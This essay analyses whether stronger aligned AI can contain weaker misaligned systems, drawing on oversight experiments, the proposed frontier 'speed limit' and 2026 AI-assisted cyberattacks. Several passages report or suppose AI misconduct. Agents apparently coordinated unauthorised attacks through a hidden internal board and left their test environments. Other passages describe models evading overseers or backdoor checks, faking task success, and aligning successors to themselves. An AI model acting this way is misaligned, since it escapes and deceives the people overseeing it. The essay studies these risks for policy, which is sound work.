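| 99% | 9% |

Attackers do best when they and the defenders both search fairly hard for flaws, because the two sides find different ones and the attackers almost always have one that still works. If neither side searches hard, attackers rarely find anything, and if both find nearly every flaw, almost nothing is left to exploit.

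This partly supports the idea that stronger aligned systems can contain weaker misaligned ones. If attackers find half the flaws and defenders find 99 per cent, the chance that the attackers find a way in falls from 94 per cent to 5 per cent. But the defenders have to be extremely thorough. If they find 90 per cent, still far more than the attackers, the chance is 40 per cent.

It also means that better AI on both sides could make a field more dangerous for years before making it safer, and the turning point is hard to predict. The calculation assumes that the supply of flaws is fixed and defenders repair every flaw they find. In practice, new software brings new flaws, and repairs take time to reach every machine.

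### Scattered systems and coordinated ones

When a task requires cooperation, a thousand agents that can't communicate may be little more dangerous than one. The blog essay *“Redundant” AI alignment* offers a simple way to quantify this. It models a group of AI systems that watch one another and try to shut down any member that goes out of control. When *M* of them cooperate, the essay adds up their capabilities and divides the total by *M*^*c*, where *c* measures how inefficiently they cooperate. They cooperate perfectly at *c* = 0, while at *c* = 1 a group of equals achieves no more than one of its members would alone.

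The same formula applies to misaligned systems that combine against an aligned leader. Suppose the leader is ten times as capable as each of them. Ten of them can match it if they cooperate perfectly, but it takes a hundred if *c* is 0.5, and no number is enough if *c* is 1. The benefit of the leader's rank therefore depends heavily on how well the weaker systems work together, which testing one system at a time doesn't measure.

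Crawley and Tanaka show how cooperation could also decide whether a rogue population survives. In their model, the population loses a fixed fraction of its agents in each round. If the agents work separately, adding more of them raises gains and losses in proportion, so the population's size doesn't affect whether it grows. If they pool their discoveries, a larger group is more likely to succeed, and there can be a critical size above which the population grows.

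Suppose, for illustration, that a population loses 10 per cent of its agents per round and a successful attempt adds one new agent for every two existing ones. The population grows if more than 20 per cent of attempts succeed. Agents that work alone and succeed 5 per cent of the time will die out. If a thousand of them pool their work and succeed 30 per cent of the time, the population grows by 5 per cent per round, though no individual agent has improved. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that safety tests on a few agents can't show that a large population is safe, and they propose testing gradually larger populations in controlled conditions.

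Their model, which they present as a toy model, makes growth easier than it would really be, because it assumes that large populations never run short of computers to take over and are no easier to detect than small ones. But Crawley and Tanaka describe a real incident in which agents at OpenAI set up a message board inside the company's systems, used it to share security flaws, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside companies.

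In the model, the dangerous level of ability also depends on the defences. If defenders in the example removed 20 per cent of agents per round, attempts would have to succeed more than 40 per cent of the time for the population to grow, and the group of a thousand would shrink. A threshold for replication should therefore rise when defences improve, but a rank-relative rule would raise it whenever the leading models improved, even if nobody had used them for defence.

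*“Redundant” AI alignment* uses its formula to estimate how well a group of mostly aligned systems could contain a misaligned one. It assumes that each system has, on average, a 5 per cent chance of going out of control, and that the rogue system probably has an advantage because it can choose when to act. If improvements multiply a system's capability, capabilities are roughly log-normally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most systems are then fairly ordinary, and a few are far more capable than the rest.

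Early on, the gaps in capability between systems are small. Under the essay's assumptions, the chance of a catastrophe is then 15 per cent or less with ten systems and 1 per cent or less with 200, at 95 per cent confidence. After many more improvements, a system one standard deviation above the median is about 24 times as capable as the median, up from about 2.7 times at the start. At that stage, the chance of catastrophe is often above 10 per cent even with 200 systems, because the others may not be able to stop the most capable one.

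That result supports Barak's focus on the leaders, since the best system's alignment matters more as its lead grows. But the result assumes that each system improves independently of the others. In practice, developers copy one another's methods, and the performance of the leading models has been converging. The essay also assumes that each system's capability and its decision to go out of control are independent of the others'. It leaves open what would happen if several misaligned systems secretly worked together.

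### Whether the leader has the same flaw

In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that the alignment of the first advanced AI system is likely to be highly correlated with that of the systems built after it. One reason is that training a model costs far more than running it, so people run many copies of a few models. Another is that developers tend to adopt the training methods that worked for their rivals.

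If Hubinger is right, a world of misaligned weak systems and aligned strong ones is fairly unlikely, because alignment methods would either work for most systems or fail for the leaders too. The first advanced system would then be extremely important, as the argument for focusing on leaders implies, but a leader might also be misaligned when people need it to contain the others.

Finding that a weaker system is misaligned could be strong evidence that the leader is misaligned too. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 10 per cent chance that the usual alignment methods don't work, in which case every system is misaligned. If they do work, the leader is aligned, but each weaker system still has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned because someone made a mistake. If a randomly chosen weaker system turns out to be misaligned, the chance that the leader is misaligned rises from 10 per cent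 to about 53 per cent.

The inference fails if someone deliberately misaligned the weaker system. AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, so a rogue agent may be a model that behaved well until someone changed it. Its behaviour would then be almost no evidence about the leader.

AISI's other results also suggest that systems differ more than one might expect from Hubinger's argument. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. Resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into the safeguards. These tests concern misuse, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment, but they show that developers with similar technology can get very different results.

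Exact copies of a model have the same weights and so the same tendencies, but those tendencies may show up differently in different situations. In Air and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-122B refused to attack the first machine 62 per cent of the time. Its copies never refused at the second machine and refused 78 per cent of the time at the third. The comparison isn't clean, because the instructions and targets varied, but it is a reason not to judge a whole population by a few well-behaved members.

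Distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, are a less certain case. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model could pick up a misaligned model's tendencies by training on lists of numbers the misaligned model had written, even after the researchers filtered the lists. The effect largely disappeared when the two models did not start from the same base model. A small model distilled from a larger one in the same family could therefore share the larger model's flaws even if no one could see them in the training data.

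If a rogue population appeared, investigators would need to find out which model it came from and whether anyone had altered it. If it turned out to be an unaltered relative of the leading model, it would be unwise to have the leading model hunt it down before checking the leading model for the same flaw.

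## A waiting period before a new leading model helps build the next

Checking a leading model for flaws is harder than checking any other model, because no stronger aligned system exists to check it. The best available checker is usually the previous leading model. Many AI safety researchers hope this will be enough, and that each aligned generation will help people align the next. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would slow this process by making companies wait before they use a new leading model to build the next one.

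### How one generation could align the next

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* presents the chain argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the essay, the main danger in the book is a sudden jump, in which developers train an AI in a setting where it can't do much harm and nobody can predict what it will do once it is vastly more powerful. The essay argues that no generation of AI has to make that jump.

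Developers would start with agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months. People can still check tasks of this length. Developers would ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks. That system would then build one that people can trust in other fields, such as leadership and diplomacy.

The essay suggests two ways a weaker agent could judge a stronger one. Many 12-month agents could work together to grade a single 24-month agent. They could also collect hard forecasting questions from historical records, withhold the answers, and mark the stronger agent's attempts.

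The essay calls this a "basin of instruction following", because a partly aligned system would tend to produce a better aligned one, much as a ball rolls towards the bottom of a bowl. People wouldn't have to start with an AI they could trust with unlimited power. Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks it may be much easier to align AIs just capable enough to take over safety research than to align wildly superhuman ones directly. He also thinks these less capable AIs need not share all human values.

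Holden Karnofsky proposes in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* that the early links could be deliberately limited systems, such as ones that imitate what a particular human would write or that know nothing about human psychology. These could do a huge amount of research on aligning later, less limited systems. But they could also do a huge amount of research on making AI more capable, so Karnofsky's hope depends on the leading developers putting safety first.

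Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment for superintelligence would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving alignment. The essay's reply is that a thousand copies of a trustworthy one-year researcher might solve the problem.

Other critics think the problem starts earlier, because nobody knows how to give any AI, weak or strong, a specific goal. A weak system that behaves well may just be too weak to do harm. One commenter on the essay recalled a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the people grading it couldn't tell the difference. An AI trained to do alignment research might likewise learn to write plans that only look sound.

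A misaligned model could also do damage long before it could seize power. It would only have to align its successor to itself instead of to people, and could leave seizing power to a more capable descendant.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether alignment comes in degrees. If it does, a system that is aligned enough for research can help produce a better one. If an AI either shares its makers' aims or opposes them, there is no partial alignment to improve on, and each system in the chain passes the original fault to the next. The essay leaves open how hard it is to get into the basin, and it treats an AI takeover as plausible.

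### How errors compound

Even a good start may not last, because each handover could fail. The table shows how quickly the risk grows if failures are independent.

| Chance that each handover works | All work over 5 generations | Over 10 | Over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

To be 99 per cent sure of ten generations, people would need each handover to work about 99.9 per cent of the time.

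Assuming that faults in successive generations are independent may be too optimistic, because a small fault in one generation can make a fault in the next more likely. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how later updates can build on earlier mistakes. If developers use outputs that the evaluation system has approved to revise that same system, its blind spots may get worse with each round.

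In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) show faults building up in this way. They trained models to answer without an extra cue as they would have answered with it. After each round, the updated model became the teacher for the next. The training used 20 harmful requests that the models already refused or answered safely, and the cue could be as innocent as the word "Excellent". On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, one model's compliance rate rose from 31 to 97 per cent. The models still did well at mathematics and at following ordinary instructions, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the change.

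These results probably overstate the danger to a real chain of models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported results from roughly the worst point in each model's training, each round was a small update rather than a new generation, and nobody corrected the drift. Models trained on randomly chosen harmless requests did not become misaligned. But the effect was worse in larger models, which is evidence against the hope that it will go away as models improve.

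Assuming that each generation succeeds or fails independently may also be too pessimistic. If developers use one method throughout, and it has a 90 per cent chance of always working and otherwise always fails, the chance that all ten generations succeed is 90 per cent, rather than the 35 per cent implied by independence.

People can also reject a bad successor and try again. If one attempt in ten is bad, and checks catch 80 per cent of the bad ones without rejecting any good ones, only about 2 per cent of the successors that pass will be bad. The chance of getting through ten generations without a bad successor then rises from about 35 to 80 per cent. *SAHOO* (2026) tested broadly similar checks, which measured how far a system's outputs drifted between rounds of self-improvement. The checks kept the paper's measures of alignment stable on three types of task while the quality of the work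 improved. The paper leaves open whether they would still work on a system that was trying to fool them, as a misaligned leading model might be.

### Weak overseers and strong models

Experiments can partly show how well a weaker model can check a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop an opponent, the "Houdini", from evading oversight.

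Engels and colleagues measured general ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, with ratings from a website where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer. At a gap of 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven. The researchers fitted curves to their results and estimated how often oversight would succeed across that gap.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
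|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two stronger models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random in Debate would be right half the time, so its much better figure isn't directly comparable to the others. In all four estimates, the overseer can already work through a chain of intermediate models if that helps, and the rates fall further as the gap grows.

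The games do give some reason to hope that developers can choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer. In Debate and Wargames, greater intelligence helped the overseers but gave their opponents little or no advantage. In Backdoor Code, smarter models succeeded more often because their flawed programs were more likely to work, not because they hid the flaws better.

The same study analyses how long a chain should be. The overseer's chance of success at each step is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is the opponent's advantage in that game, and the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step. For example, a game might give the overseer a 400-point advantage against an equally intelligent opponent, and the target model might be 800 points more intelligent than the first overseer. This example assumes that extra intelligence helps both sides equally.

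| Number of steps | Gap in intelligence at each step | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps help at first, as the chain argument implies, but eventually the extra handovers add more risk than the smaller gaps remove. If the overseer has no advantage in the game over an equally intelligent system, a chain is no better than a single step.

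These were short games in which researchers told the models to misbehave, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues say that dependencies between steps could make errors grow or shrink. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of how often a real handover would fail.

Rank matters for oversight because only the leading model has to be overseen entirely by less capable overseers. A stronger aligned system could check a model in third place, if its owner made it available. That is a reason to take special care with each new leader, but not to stop checking the others, since a company may not have access to a rival's better model.

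### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei (2026) made the general case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, which Amodei attributed mainly to recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet.

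Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models. Amodei thought slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, and they used that time to work on alignment.

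*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejects a pause, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The speed limit is the fourth principle. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data, which Amodei considers unremarkable. In the extreme case, an AI could build its successor, which would then build its own successor, with no human involvement or understanding. To separate these cases, the law would set a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. During that time, a company could not use "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more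 capable.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after it trains "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research or sell it during that time. Amodei has said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

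Both formulas leave open whether the frontier is the company's own best model or the best model anywhere, and the two readings produce very different rules. Suppose one company finishes a leading model on 1 January and has to wait 60 days, and a rival finishes an equally good model on 2 March. If the frontier is the best model anywhere, the rival has not advanced it and can use its model at once. Both companies then start using their models on the same day, and the leader has lost its whole lead in AI-assisted research.

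If the rule compares a new model with the company's own previous model, the rival has to wait too. This version fits the chain argument better, because the danger at a handover comes from the gap between a model and whoever is checking it. The rule then doesn't really depend on rank, although its threshold still moves with each new model.

"Significantly greater" also needs a definition. A company could release ten versions, each 5 per cent better than the last, and end up with a model 63 per cent better than the original without any single step looking significant. A law could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed a waiting period.

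Besides this moving trigger, Amodei supports fixed ones that would block models if they "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The waiting period limits how quickly a company can use each advance, while a capability threshold can stop a model regardless of its rank or how long the company has waited.

### How much time the wait would buy

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulations, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because research continues with the best AI model that has already completed its wait, and that model is only slightly behind.

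A simpler calculation shows that the wait slows research more when AI progress is faster. If AI progress doubles the speed of research every six months, a company limited to models 60 days old works at about 79 per cent of the speed it would otherwise reach. With a 14-day wait, it works at about 95 per cent. But if research speed doubled every 60 days, the 60-day wait would halve the company's speed. This fits Amodei's description of the rule as a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

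*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock's figures come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement with these estimates is weak evidence that either set is right.

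On any of these estimates, the proposal falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. If the trend in Gould and Bostock's results stayed linear, a wait of roughly six months would produce a one-year delay. The agency could impose a wait that long under Amodei's plan, but the companies would have a strong reason to fight it.

### Criticisms and replies

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day trial almost worthless. If six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days, and only if all progress stopped during each wait. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do, and objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait on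 its own.

Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial position or the United States' lead. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Lifland expects that postponing the training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect. He sees more value in the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise the technique.

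Lifland's larger objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to help get one. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but thinks AI can be built safely without a pause. They disagree much more about how hard alignment is than about whether a waiting period would help.

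In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Amodei has to believe careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy of leading the field while setting an example makes no sense. Mowshowitz doubts that they can, and points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that it can, but thinks the example has more influence when the company leads.

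The waiting period may be worth more than the days of delay it adds, because it also gives people time to check the new model before it helps build the next one. In the earlier example, where checks caught 80 per cent of bad successors, the chain had about an 80 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. If the extra weeks let people catch 90 per cent, that chance would rise to about 90 per cent, even if superintelligence arrived on the same date.

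This benefit depends on the risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators in Amodei's other principles, because a company could otherwise wait 60 days and learn nothing. The resident evaluators would also have to confirm that the company was observing the waiting period, since outsiders can't see which model its researchers are using.

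## Cyberattacks with weaker models, and stronger models for defenders

A waiting period gives people time to check a new model. In 2026, AI companies also gave software defenders time to prepare by letting them use the best models for finding security flaws before anyone else. Meanwhile, attackers often used cheap open-weight models or bought access to closed ones from illegal resellers. The year was therefore a partial test of whether stronger systems can contain weaker ones.

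It was only partial because most of the attacks were misuse by people. Apart from a few incidents in which agents left their test environments, the attacks are poor evidence about misaligned systems but much better evidence about how quickly defenders can use a better model to make computers safer.

### A head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic argued that the software industry needed time to prepare, and Willison (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that, according to TechInformed, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain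 critical software.

By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, across more than 15 countries. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

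The successors came out in two versions. Approved defenders can use Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, and the public can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards. The safeguards are hard to get right because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the user wants to fix or exploit it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

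Fixing flaws has gone much more slowly than finding them. The partners worked on their own software, and Anthropic scanned open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. In May, Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of the 23,019 flaws from this scan were serious. It has since published a running count, which the security company VulnCheck follows.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws found | Reported to maintainers or made public | Marked as fixed |
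|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 |
| 9 November | 37,966 | 7,349 | 217 |

The May figures for reports and fixes come from the Cloud Security Alliance, and the September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The November row comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes.

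At that pace, maintainers would need about 80 years to fix the flaws already made public. That figure can't be right as a forecast, and the count has several problems. Most of the findings were not yet in the public record, so many maintainers may not have heard of them. Some findings also aren't worth fixing. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

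The wider industry was also fixing far more than 217 flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Large companies and well-staffed projects seem to have used the head start well, but small projects had more trouble.

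The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the head start was as large as Anthropic suggests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic has not released the details outsiders would need to check. If he is right, attackers with other models could have found many of the same flaws all along. The slow repairs would then matter even more, because defenders would have had less time than they thought.

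Funding may be part of the problem. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source groups. Maintainers can use the credits to find flaws and write patches, but someone still has to read each report and decide how to respond.

### The autumn attacks

In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says the agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but didn't give the attackers abilities that a typical attacker lacked.

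Other countries saw something similar. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Investigators think AI played a part in many of these breaches, but the figure counts breaches whether or not AI was involved, and companies may also have become quicker to report them. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

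These reports fit badly with the simplest version of the containment argument. The rise began five months after defenders got Mythos-class models, and attackers with cheaper models still got in through weaknesses that people already knew how to fix. A defender doesn't need a leading model to replace an old password or install last year's update, but someone still has to do it, and having a better model available elsewhere doesn't ensure that anyone will.

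Resold access complicates the test because a reseller may offer a leading closed model, so some of the attackers may have used models about as good as the defenders'. Anthropic's list of articles on *Security* includes a September report on eight months of attempts to misuse Claude. A rule that applies to the leading models would cover this kind of misuse, but not an attack using a downloaded open-weight model a few months behind.

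Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers. An attacker who crashes a stranger's server loses very little, while a hospital that lets an AI agent change its network could cut off its own doctors' access. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. So even if both sides had the same model, attackers might get more out of it.

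Some of the evidence from the autumn is good for defenders. Software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but as of November experts had seen no matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws. That is compatible with the NCSC's later report, because an attack can use AI without using a newly discovered flaw. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Either defenders usually fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, or most of the flaws were of little use to an attacker.

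### The PHP flaws

The best-documented case is a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by perhaps 70 per cent of websites. Under certain conditions, the flaws let a stranger take control of a web server. Most of the early dates below come from The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of one flaw, but nobody finds a way to exploit it. |
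| 30 July 2026 | The security company Calif starts an audit of PHP. |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report that the problem is critical. |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first attempt at exploitation. |
| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks. |
| 21 October | The PHP project releases the patches, a day earlier than planned. |
| 22 October | The internet company Cloudflare counts millions of attempts. |
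| 23–24 October | Attackers carry out most of a series of break-ins to 24 firewalls. |
| 26 October | A researcher reports 35 successful attacks on decoy servers. |

Strong models clearly helped find the flaws. Calif worked through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). In 12 days, the audit established what PHP's own developers had suspected in 2024 but not shown. But having the strongest model did not guarantee success. The project had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, yet The PHP Foundation credits the later reports from Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz with making the full danger clear.

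The patch then took 71 days. The flaws were in parts of PHP that almost every request uses, and each possible fix risked breaking other software or slowing it down. For months before August, the security team failed to agree on which risk to take, because it made decisions by consensus. The PHP Foundation calls this "a structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority votes.

*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. Since July, they had published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. They used AI to sort the reports, which other people had also used AI to write.

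The secret got out through ordinary human mistakes. Tom's Hardware reports in *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* that a forum user broke the news embargo without knowing it existed. Greig (2026) recounts in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. The PHP Foundation also accuses Chainguard, a company that had received the patch in advance, of shipping it before the agreed time, which let attackers study the fix while other users were still waiting.

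At least one attacker may not have needed the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the news began to spread. Whoever made those attempts had either heard about the flaws privately or found them independently.

Publishing the patch led to a surge in attempts to exploit the flaws. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution. But officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attempts by the next day, and Germany's cyber agency said the flaws were harder to exploit than it had expected.

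A few successful attacks followed. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that one security company had counted at least six by 29 October. Another company, Dream, described the campaign against the 24 firewalls, two of which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream suspects a Chinese attacker who used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and had also installed Anthropic's Claude Code. It is unclear how much of the work any of these models did, so the campaign doesn't show whether a weaker model was enough.

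By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known breaches doesn't settle the question, because people spent the first week patching servers and taking them offline. But many servers went unpatched and still weren't breached. The PHP project no longer fixes versions older than 8.2, and Greig cites an estimate that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a fix. If attacks had been easy, far more of those systems should have been breached. In the first week, they were probably protected more by the difficulty of the attack than by how quickly people responded.

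That protection may not last. The security company Trail of Bits has a working attack that it has not released. Its chief executive calls it "production-grade" and says it works on standard servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Once attackers can build one too, every unpatched server will be in much more danger than it was in October.

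### What a lag of a few months means

How soon attackers can do the same depends partly on how far their models trail the leading ones. Epoch AI estimated in May that open-weight models were four months behind in general capability and six to seven months behind in cyber capability. Kinniment and colleagues at METR found in November that the length of software task a leading model can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If open-weight models follow the same path with a delay, leading models can complete tasks 2^(*lag in months*/3.6) times as long as open-weight models can.

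| Lag | Leaders' advantage in task length |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2 times |
| 4 months (general capability) | 2.2 times |
| 6 to 7 months (cyber) | 3.2 to 3.8 times |
| 7.2 months | 4 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

For example, if the leading model can handle a task that takes a skilled person 24 hours, a model 7.2 months behind can handle one that takes about six. The leading model's advantage is large, but six hours of skilled work is enough for many attacks on badly maintained systems.

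The conversion is rough because METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work, and a model that can complete tasks four times as long won't necessarily find four times as many flaws.

When task lengths doubled every seven months, a seven-month lag gave the leaders a twofold advantage in task length. At the current, faster pace, the same lag gives them an almost fourfold advantage. Supporters of rank-relative rules could fairly point to this larger capability lead. But defenders still have only seven months to install patches, and improvements in the leading model don't get old servers updated any sooner.

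### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It starts when a leading model first gains a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. Toner argues that keeping the ability from spreading gets harder as the ability gets cheaper, so governments should prepare before the interval ends. Pilz and colleagues' model of how capabilities spread leads to much the same advice.

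*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how society could prepare by making harmful uses less likely (for cyberattacks, by prosecuting criminals), stopping them from causing harm (by patching software), or limiting the damage afterwards (by keeping good backups). Backups are especially useful because they work even against undiscovered flaws.

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use such a period. A lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, counted from April, would have ended in October or November. Anthropic's forecast in June implied that many rivals would catch up between December 2026 and June 2027. By either estimate, the period was short compared with the normal pace of fixing software flaws. Anthropic describes the software industry's convention as disclosing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the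 patch comes sooner.

For PHP, 71 days of work on the patch would fit into a four-month lag and leave about 50 days for installing it. That might be enough for a company with a good technical team. It is no help to the owner of a server that can't receive the patch at all. Greig cites a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses with PHP versions that the project no longer supports, out of 5.1 million running PHP. (Not all of these are necessarily vulnerable.)

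### Rank, lead or the speed of repair

The leaders' rank mattered most for finding the flaws, and their lead gave the PHP developers time to write a patch before most attackers knew the flaws existed. Rank and lead did little for the victims of the other autumn attacks, who mostly needed to fix well-known weaknesses. A regulator who had exempted weaker models in April because defenders now had Mythos would have overlooked the work of repairing the flaws it could find.

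Supporters of the containment argument can reasonably answer that better models will speed up repairs too. According to Anthropic, many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before releasing it. The model could also help them rewrite old programs in languages that rule out some common kinds of flaw. If this works, a better leading model will make weaker ones less dangerous, at least to companies that control their own software and can update it automatically.

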